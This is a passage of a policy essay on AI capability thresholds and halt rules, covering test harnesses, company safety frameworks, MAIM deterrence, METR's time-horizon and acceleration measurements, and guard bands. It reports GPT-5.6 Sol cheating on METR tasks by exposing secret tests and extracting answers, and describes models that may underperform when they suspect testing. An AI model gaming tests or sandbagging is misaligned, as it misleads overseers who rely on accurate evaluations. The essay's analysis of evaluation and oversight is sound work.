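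The two setups used different harnesses, the software that presents the task to a model, passes on its actions and controls what it can remember. The foundation uses the standard harness for comparisons because it is the same for every developer's model. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to help its models manage long tasks.

On the hypothetical ladder with a halt at 85, Astra would have been far below the trigger on one harness and far above it on the other. Both scores are accurate. The standard harness is the fair choice for ranking models, but a safety test should use the stronger one, because a capable attacker would. A halt rule that named only the test and the trigger score would let the developer choose the harness.

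OpenAI wanted a high score on ARC-AGI-3, so it had good reason to get the best performance it could from its model. If a high score triggered a halt, a developer would instead have an incentive to get a low one.

Ordinary haste can also lower a score. In its 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its dangerous-capability tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before it answers, or "best-of-N", in which the model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best. A model that succeeds at a task 20 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Without the company's disclosure, outsiders could not have known that the scores were too low.

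### What outsiders can infer about intent

Experts were worried about self-assessment before most of these decisions. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, questioned 166 experts in the autumn of 2024 for a project involving the University of Oxford and the OECD. Participants generally agreed that conflicts of interest could influence how companies set and evaluate thresholds, and that a company might underestimate risks, "whether intentionally or unintentionally", to stay below one. They also thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. The survey is evidence that experts consider the danger real, but it didn't examine any company's conduct.

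*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores are not simply due to an impossible standard.

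Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to say afterwards whether they broke a commitment. Several also measure their risk against that of competitors, so they could all lower their standards together without any of them breaking its own policy. But the study scored written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. It also came before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so Anthropic earned its first place with a policy that no longer applies.

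The companies' actual decisions look better than these assessments might suggest. With Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, the developers had some room to claim that a threshold had not yet been crossed, but each time they chose the higher level of protection or declared the threshold crossed. They would be unlikely to make those choices if they had a firm policy of staying just below their thresholds. None of the published documents shows a company tuning a model to stay under a limit.

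Conscientiousness is only one explanation for this pattern. Declaring a model dangerously capable also advertises its power, and does the company little harm if it can release the model anyway. Astra was the only one of the four whose declaration came with substantial delays, and it still reached customers within a month of the first warning. None of these cases shows what a company would do at a threshold that required it to stop for a year.

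The record also favours the companies, because it includes only the near misses that they measured and chose to report. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025, it found a human uplift trial only at Anthropic. A company that runs no such trial cannot get a borderline result from one, such as 2.53 against a limit of 2.8. Anthropic's borderline decisions are therefore partly a sign that it looked harder than others, and a lack of borderline results does not show that a developer was more careful.

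Outsiders would most like to know the company's reasons in the case of Mythos 5. The staff who ran the tests and redrafted CB-2 know whether the results influenced the new wording. Anthropic promises to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, who can report suspected breaches anonymously. But its policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model over the threshold for AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic doesn't have to show an outside reviewer the full evidence for a decision about biological weapons unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks it to.

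## A red line around automated AI research

An AI model that speeds up AI research brings every other dangerous capability closer, leaving less time to prepare. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold for automating AI research is the only one that can require the company to delay development. Some strategists want governments to treat fully automated AI research as a red line and enforce it by sabotaging one another's AI projects.

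### Sabotage as the response

The best-known version of this plan comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, because the rival could use it to dominate every other state or could lose control of it and endanger them all. Other states would therefore try to disable the project early, and a government that expected this would have little reason to start. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

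Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. AI that helps human researchers, as it does today, doesn't count. If one AI could do world-class research at 100 times human speed, ten thousand copies would match a million researchers. Even a tenfold speed-up overall would fit a decade of progress into a year. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state that ran the process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

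They arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder:

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
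| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

A government could start with the mildest responses and escalate only if its rival pressed on. That gives it options short of war, as Maass advises for states facing salami tactics. But MAIM's ladder only ranks the responses. Unlike a halt ladder, it doesn't specify what level of capability triggers each response below its single red line.

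Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in a voluntary halt at a capability threshold. They expect armed forces to want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking. They think that without verification and a threat of force, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own.

### A speed-up with no obvious step

David Abecassis, who later helped write MIRI's draft treaty, criticised MAIM in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Three of his seven conditions for successful deterrence concern the red line. A state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. He thinks MAIM's main weakness is that it lacks such a line.

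His objection about small steps is that AI's help to researchers grows smoothly. Suppose AI made research 5 percent faster each month. Research would be about twice as fast after 14 months and five times as fast after 33. Because each month would differ so little from the last, a government that launched a cyberattack in any given month would struggle to explain why it had tolerated the previous month's pace.

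Abecassis also doubts that an earlier line, around models that can automate research, would be easier to draw. A company that trains a better programming model also gets a better AI researcher, even if it didn't intend to, and new tools can add to the model's abilities after it has been tested. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat depends on others being able to monitor the line, and they would need the inspections to do that. He would rather deter states from making the most advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, which outsiders can observe, though he accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

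Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States could also gradually add computing power and enlarge its training runs, so that China never saw a jump sharp enough to justify intervening.

### Can a vague line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered these critics in September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They think a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation on its own is a clear enough case for sabotage. Most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which they say leaves time to act. More importantly, they argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has specified how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Governments can begin with a vague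 line and sharpen it in talks about specific developments. If the talks fail, an early act of minor sabotage would show the other side that it had gone too far.

This argument works better against a leap than against small steps. A government knows it is near the line, wherever the line is, when it considers blacking out a whole country, but not when its laboratories automate another 2 percent of their research. Delaney gives Russian flights into NATO airspace as an example of useful ambiguity. NATO countries have no bright line for when they would shoot down a jet or drone, and Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they never would. That seems right, but these intrusions are small and repeated, so ambiguity may have kept them small without stopping them.

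Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the law constrains people's behaviour with deliberately vague terms such as "reasonable". They describe tax law as one of the few areas without such terms, and as particularly fragile. Nvidia's H20 chip showed that precise limits can be fragile, but they overstate the contrast, because tax law has vague standards too. American businesses can deduct "ordinary and necessary" expenses, and courts can disregard a transaction that has no real purpose except to save tax. Most taxpayers can work out what they owe from the exact figures, and the vague standards help catch some of the people who design around them.

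A vague legal standard also depends on a court. A judge decides what "reasonable" meant in one case and publishes the reasons, so the next person has a better idea of where the line is. The United States and China have no such judge, so each would decide for itself whether the other had gone too far, and might respond with a cyberattack that the other considered unprovoked. Talks could do some of what a court does, but only if each government revealed a good deal about its own research.

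Abecassis is therefore more convincing on gradual progress, while Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing on an open dash for superintelligence. Delaney puts the chance that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months at about 25 percent. He gets this by multiplying a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be powerless if only the United States had superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that it would then turn to sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down.

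### Five times as fast, or twice as fast

AI companies have tried to define the red line numerically. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or if it produces a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The company must be able to sustain that faster pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

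Anthropic chose a twofold acceleration as its threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July 2026. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, but wrote in a personal capacity.

| | OpenAI's Critical level | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | 5 times the pace of 2024 | 2 times the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research |
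| Evidence | The pace is sustainable for several months | The company observes the pace or expects it |
| Cause | The model produces the improvement | AI is a plausible cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs |
| Response | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Delay development only in certain competitive situations |

Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic also planned to strengthen its protection against theft and monitor its internal AI use more closely by the time it reached its threshold. The company with the earlier trigger therefore had the weaker response.

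A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that OpenAI's level would trigger a halt too late. If "several months" means six, a model could deliver as much progress as 30 months of research at the 2024 pace before the halt applied, which the post calls roughly three years. This estimate assumes that research jumps straight from its old speed to five times as fast. If it sped up steadily over the preceding year instead, that year would add another 36 months of progress.

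The post's complaint about measurement is at least as serious. OpenAI doesn't define a generation, "several months" or a superhuman research scientist, so two honest people could interpret the same evidence differently. Outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber dangers, but the system card lists none that tested it for self-improvement.

Overall progress is also a late sign of automation, as Cotra's reasoning shows. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. Suppose each normally contributes half. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where both matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times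 as much labour. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much, then raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first.

On the same assumptions, a fivefold acceleration would require methods to improve nine times as fast and researchers to get 81 times as much done. The model is crude, but it suggests that AI would be doing most of the work long before OpenAI's level applied.

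### One model, three time horizons

Outside testing could replace some of a company's own judgement. METR measures the "time horizon" of AI models. It estimates how long skilled people take to complete each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that task length means the time a person takes, not the time the model spends working.

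In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its submissions to expose the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
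|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The figures can differ so much because they depend on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on six and fails two. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure and 80 percent if it counts as success. If the testers leave out the six, the rate is two out of four, or 50 percent. The curve therefore passes 50 percent at a different task length under each method.

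If one of the halt thresholds were set at 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it under METR's standard method and above it under either alternative. Agreeing on the scoring method beforehand would help but wouldn't settle this case, because both published intervals include 24 hours. The longer one extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust and regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

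The scoring rule also affects what a developer gains when its model cheats. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats often scores lower and stays further from a halt, even though it may be able to do some of the tasks honestly. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a developer would have some influence over the cheating rate too.

METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put the model below even the High level for self-improvement. METR's conclusion is reasonable, but METR reached it by weighing many kinds of evidence, not by comparing a measurement with a fixed threshold. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post,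 though METR did not change its conclusions as a result.

The forum post criticising OpenAI proposes a halt when METR's 50 percent horizon passes two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. Two months is about 350 hours at 40 hours a week. If horizons double every three and a half months, as the post assumes, a developer would reach the limit in about 17 months from a horizon of 11.3 hours, eight months from 71 hours, and little more than one month from 270 hours. The proposal is more precise than OpenAI's wording, but nobody yet has a test with which to enforce it. By early September, METR's public chart still had no reading for GPT-5.6 Sol or any later model.

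METR has also tried a measure closer to AI research, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It compares what people and AI models must spend to get the same improvement, and gives the budget above which people are better value. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each 1 percent gain cost people about $2,500. The models' break-even budgets ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the best model, Opus 4.8, improved training speed by about 1.5 percent. A real gain in training speed is harder to fake than a passed test, but METR's figure for the human cost is very uncertain, and one contest is a narrow sample of AI research.

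### From under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months

Anthropic's figures show a gradual approach to the red line. Its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each engineer added per day was steady from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and reached eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic thinks this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

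In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was under 1 percent in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The index measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI can also speed up the other 74 percent by helping the people who lead it, which the index doesn't measure. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained twofold acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

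### A reading of 1.97 against a threshold of 2

Anthropic may already have been at its threshold. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, but a private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

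METR was right about the wording, because a gap of 0.03 is far smaller than any believable error in such an estimate. The private figures gave Anthropic little basis for a public statement that put it below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

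METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study published the same day, 5 November, is the best outside evidence so far. METR had 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence, METR estimated the acceleration at about twofold but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

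The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that most of the help came from AI assisting people who remained in charge. The red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* excludes AI-assisted research, so progress had roughly doubled without crossing it. METR (2026) had raised a similar problem in May, criticising an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

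Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's own reservations about the exact figure: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20 percent higher than the one METR used, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. Staff estimates suggest a greater acceleration. Employees thought the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, close to Cotra's figure of ten, but METR treated these quick polls as very weak evidence.

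In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam is more sceptical about benchmarks in general. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handles much shorter tasks in everyday work than benchmark trends imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than those trends predicted. This weakens forecasts based on benchmarks, but we can infer little from it about Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable data.

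In early November, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say it had done so, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before the amendment, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research.

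A trigger that includes expected progress lets a developer respond before the acceleration is over, which is an advantage over one that requires months of proof. But it also makes the date of the crossing depend largely on the company's own forecast. Anthropic could have defended a later date, since it had a new model below the threshold and an interval that extended down to 1.5. It declared the threshold met anyway, although it could keep developing after doing so because the threshold did not trigger an automatic halt.

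### What a rival government could have seen

A foreign government would have had trouble following this from outside. As thezvi notes, the scores of Anthropic's released models alone could still support the view that progress had not sped up. The change became clear only when METR added the company's unreleased models, which is also why METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Even with internal data and interviews, METR could only narrow the acceleration to between 1.5 and 2.8, and a spy agency with stolen fragments of the same data would probably do worse.

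Greater openness would help, but it could also help others move faster. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drove the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Governments that tried to define a red line more precisely through talks, as Hendrycks and Khoja propose, would face the same difficulty, because the details that could prove how close one side was to automating its research might also help the other side do the same.

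## What the cases share, and which rules make small steps count

In all seven cases, people could gain a good deal without crossing the line a rule-maker had drawn. The cases differ in how hard anyone tried to stay below it and in what the rule-maker could do in response.

| Case | What the rule measured | How people stayed below | How the rule-maker answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Control of land | Seizures too small to fight over | Usually accepted the loss or imposed sanctions | Many gains lasted |
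| Ordinary regulation | Declared staff, cash per deposit, size of a project | False headcounts, splitting | Banned deliberate splitting of cash, counted the combined effects of projects | Splitting became riskier, but the false headcounts continued |
| Nuclear test limit | Yield inferred from seismic waves | Tests close to 150 kilotons, with disputed readings | Measured large tests on site | Agreement on method came just before testing ended |
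| Chip exports | Computing performance and link speed | Chips redesigned to fit | Rewrote the limits | Each redesign sold freely for 7 to 17 months |
| Compute thresholds | Operations used in training | Training in stages, more efficient methods | The EU and California add up one developer's stages | Work shared between companies can still escape |
| Safety frameworks | Companies' own tests and judgement | Borderline findings, reworded thresholds | Companies police themselves | Early safeguards, but no long halt |
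| Automated AI research | Pace of research, or who leads it | Gradual automation | Governments have agreed no line | Development continues |

Only some of these cases involved deliberate avoidance. Nvidia and the states that seized land stayed below the threshold on purpose, but AI research can speed up a little every month without anyone planning to stay below one. The more successful rules worked in both situations because they depended on effects, such as the combined damage from neighbouring projects, instead of motives.

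Most of the answers also came late. The nuclear limit took effect in 1976, but the two governments did not agree on how to measure large tests on site until 1990. A halt ladder for AI would need its answers from the start, since a developer might pass through several rungs while officials were still rewriting the rule.

### When stopping short is a failure

A developer that keeps its models at an accurately measured 84 to avoid a halt at 85 has obeyed the rule, just as a French firm that really has 49 employees has. Staying below the threshold is a failure of the rule only if harm accumulates below it, the danger begins just above it, or the developer can keep the measured score down while capability rises.

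Harm can accumulate below a rung, as it did with the five landowners draining a bog. A dozen widely used models at 84 might together cause more damage from fraud and cyberattacks than a single model at 86, and testing each one more accurately would not help. The rule-maker would have to lower the rung or set a limit on the total harm.

Whether a step is short depends more on how long it takes than on how many points it covers. A rule that prohibits only nuclear tests, for instance, leaves other governments almost no time to act against a country that is ready to hold one. An AI model that scores 84 may be in the same position if its developer could raise the score to 88 in a month with better tools. If the same improvement would take three years, a score of 84 is reasonably safe.

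Developers can lower a measured number without lowering what it stands for. The H800 chip met the export limit by using a slower link, but kept all its computing power. Some participants in the consultation that Schuett and colleagues ran alongside their expert survey expected the same to happen with compute thresholds. They called the thresholds gameable and cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

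An AI model could also lower its own score. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report from November 2026, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are more likely than its other recent models to say they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic was worried about predicting how the models would behave in real use. If a model held back on a capability test because it suspected a test, its developer could report a score of 84 in good faith when the model's true capability was higher.

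If none of these problems is present, the rule-maker should leave the developer alone, even if the developer admits that it stopped to avoid the halt. An official who treats every such stop as cheating will be tempted to lower the rung each time, and developers will then learn that stopping gains them nothing.

### Counting from the last review

Cumulative triggers count all change since the last full review, so small steps add up, as they have in real scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 125.8 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, at 161.3. Between those two models, the record rose in 22 steps, counting models released on the same day separately, and the median step was about one point.

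Suppose a rule had required a full review of any model that beat the previous record by at least five points. It would have applied only twice, to OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1, in September and December 2024. Over the next 16 months the record rose another 18.5 points, but no single step was large enough to require a review.

If the rule had instead counted from the last reviewed model, starting with GPT-4, it would have applied five times:

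| Model reviewed | Released | Score | Gain over the previous record | Gain since the last review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.9 | 5.9 | 10.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.6 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 2.7 | 5.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 beat the record by less than a point, so a rule based on single steps would not have triggered a review. The cumulative rule would have required one because it counts all the gains since GPT-5.

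These are records for the whole industry, and the lead often passed between companies. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. A real rule would more likely compare each new model with the last one reviewed from the same developer, but the result would have been similar. OpenAI's releases over the same period would have met the single-step trigger twice and the cumulative trigger five times. The counts are the same for Anthropic's releases from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. Neither pattern is evidence of avoidance, since no such rule existed and the companies had no reason to keep their steps small.

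The cumulative count is imprecise enough that a small score revision can change when a review happens. Epoch AI raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score from 154.72 to 155.07 in a later edition, which moved the model's gain over GPT-5 from just under five points to just over. With the later score, GPT-5.2 Pro would have triggered the fourth review in December 2025, eight weeks before Claude Opus 4.6. The 90 percent interval for GPT-5.2 Pro runs from 153.0 to 157.2, so either date is defensible.

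The scores moved because the index itself changes. Globaia, which charts Epoch's figures, notes that Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, and that earlier scores can shift by a few points. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that the index now included seven more benchmarks. Adding benchmarks makes sense for research because old tests become too easy, but a regulator who compared a new score with one recorded two years earlier might be measuring the change in the tests. Developers should therefore have to keep the last reviewed model, so that testers can run it and the new model on the same tests in the same week.

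Frequent reviews also take a lot of testers' time. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch, so a five-point trigger would require a review about every four months. METR spent 11 weeks on its study of Anthropic. That study covered much more than a capability review would, but a tester who took that long over each review would spend more than half the year on a single developer. A ten-point trigger would halve the work but let larger gains through between reviews.

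A harder problem is that every review resets the baseline. If reviewers ask only whether a new model is much more dangerous than the last one they approved, they may approve five modest steps in a row that add up to a 35-point gain they would have refused at the outset. The boy in Schelling's story got into deep water this way while his parents watched. Reviewers should judge each model against a fixed description of the danger, and publish the total change since the first review as well as the change since the last. Even then, a cumulative trigger only guarantees a review, and the reviewers may still decide not to stop anything.

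### A margin for measurement error

Suppose again that the halt is at 85, but the test is noisier, with a standard deviation of four points instead of two. A model whose true score is 86 will then read below 85 about 40 percent of the time. If the developer may run five independent tests and submit the lowest result, it will get a reading below 85 about 92 percent of the time, so the rule would hardly restrain a developer willing to keep testing.

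A guard band allows for this error. To make sure that a model with a true score of exactly 85 escapes only 5 percent of the time, the rule-maker subtracts 1.645 standard deviations from 85:

85 − 1.645 × 4 ≈ 78.4

A single test now misses a model whose true score is 86 only about 3 percent of the time. But the halt will also apply to about 20 percent of models whose true score is 75, ten points below the dangerous level.

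The rule-maker can reduce this drawback by running more tests. The average of five independent tests has a standard deviation of 4/√5, or about 1.8 points, so the rule-maker can set the halt at 82.1 under the same 5 percent standard.

| True score | Chance of a halt: one test, trigger at 85 | One test, trigger at 78.4 | Average of five tests, trigger at 82.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.6% | 20% | Under 0.1% |
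| 80 | 11% | 66% | 12% |
| 84 | 40% | 92% | 86% |
| 86 | 60% | 97% | 99% |

Running five tests costs more than running one, but far less than halting a company by mistake. A sensible rule might start with a single test. A score of 78.4 or more would put the model on hold for a few weeks while testers ran four more tests, and the average of all five scores would determine whether to halt. This rule would have a less than 5 percent chance of missing a model whose true score is 86, and would almost never halt one whose true score is 75. Every result would have to count, because a developer that could discard high scores would soon regain its advantage.

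Many developers would stop below 78.4 instead of below 85, but 78.4 is a much safer place to stop. If all true scores were equally likely beforehand, a model measured at 84 has about a 40 percent chance of having a true score above 85, compared with about 4 percent for a model measured at 78. Developers would argue over readings near 78 just as they would have argued over readings near 85, but the regulator could tolerate losing some of those arguments because the models would probably be safe.

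The developer of a model that scores 79 has a better complaint, because the rule stops its model even though the model is about 93 percent likely to be below the danger level. Whether that is fair depends on how much harm a model above 85 could do. If a mistake could kill millions of people, a 7 percent chance of making one is far too high. The same guard band would be hard to justify if online fraud only becomes somewhat easier at 85. The 5 percent standard is a choice about which mistakes matter more, and the parties should make that choice separately for each rung.

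A guard band also deals only with random error. It can't correct a consistent bias like the one in the American readings of Soviet tests, and no practical margin could cover the 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores on two harnesses.

### Rungs set by time to danger

A rung can also be based on how long it would take to get from a permitted position to a dangerous one. Negotiators used this idea in the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers. Their measure was breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to build it. Before the deal, the United States estimated this at two to three months. The negotiators wanted at least a year, so that other governments could notice and respond.

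Several limits together produced that year of breakout time. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched material, and use only about 5,000 centrifuges of an old design. Breakout time put these different quantities on a single scale, so a looser limit on the stockpile would have required a tighter one on centrifuges to keep breakout time at a year.

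President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. A year later Iran began exceeding the limits one at a time. In July 2019 it passed the limit on its stockpile and then the limit on enrichment. By January 2020 it had also dropped the restrictions on centrifuge research, resumed enrichment at the underground Fordow site, and stopped observing any limit on the number of centrifuges. It began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. Iran announced many of these steps in advance and called them reversible, because it wanted to press the remaining parties for sanctions relief.

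None of these steps produced a bomb, and each looked modest beside the one before. In early 2023 a senior Pentagon official estimated that together they had brought the breakout time down to about 12 days.

The deal did not tie any response to the estimate, though. Britain, France and Germany opened its dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not start the process of restoring UN sanctions until August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The American withdrawal explains much of this delay, because Iran could argue that the other side had broken the deal first. But the parties had also never agreed on what should happen when breakout time fell to nine months, or six, or three. A halt ladder based on time would need a stated response at each of those points.

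In September 2026, an essay proposed applying the idea to a pause in AI development. Its author would set the limit so that a skilled, well-funded team starting from permitted models would need at least two to three years to build a dangerous one, meaning a model that could do AI research fully autonomously or help someone attack people with a biological weapon. The author asks for three years because the estimate might be badly wrong. If the true figure were one year, governments would still have time to act.

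On the hypothetical ladder, the right place for the halt would then depend on the pace of progress:

| Pace of progress (points per month) | Halt for a one-year margin | Halt for a three-year margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79 | 67 |
| 1 | 73 | 49 |
| 2 | 61 | 13 |

The danger stays at 85. If better research tools doubled the pace from one point a month to two, a halt with a one-year margin would have to move down from 73 to 61, even though no model had become more capable. Every small improvement in chips, methods or AI assistance therefore counts, even if it doesn't show up in a model's score.

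The essay treats this as a difference between AI and uranium, since a more capable AI model speeds up work on the next one, while a stock of enriched uranium doesn't make centrifuges spin faster. But the steps get shorter with uranium too. Enriching natural uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed for weapons-grade material, and reaching 60 percent, which is only two-thirds of 90, takes about 99 percent of it. Judging the danger by the enrichment percentage alone would therefore badly understate it, and judging an AI model by its test scores could lead to the same mistake.

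A three-year margin would require large sacrifices. The essay estimates that full automation of AI research is only one to two years away at the current pace, so existing models would already break the rule. It suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and the 5.1 versions of Claude Mythos and Fable. Models with public weights can't be recalled, and the essay estimates that they are six to eight months behind the leaders. If everyone had to start again from those models, the time to danger would be roughly 18 to 32 months, which may still be less than two years. Strict limits on chips would have to provide the rest of the three-year margin.

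The estimate is the weakest part of the plan. Physicists can calculate how fast a given number of centrifuges will enrich uranium, but nobody has a comparable formula for AI. Two honest experts could estimate the same developer's time to danger at one year and at five. The proposal would also let an authority lower the limit whenever somebody leaked a more efficient training method, so it could order a company to destroy a previously lawful model because of a stranger's leak. Companies would fight such an order hard, and governments might refuse to enforce it.

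Time to danger is therefore more useful for deciding where to place the rungs than as a trigger. The parties could estimate it once or twice a year and move the rungs if necessary. Between revisions, they could enforce conditions that a tester can check.

Some of those conditions could be abilities that a model must have before it can do something worse. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, calls these "but for" skills and arranges them in zones that run from basic skills to a red line. To break into a company's network unaided, for instance, a model must be able to find a way in, exploit it and work out where to go next. A developer could report each of these abilities as it appeared, long before the model could do the whole job.

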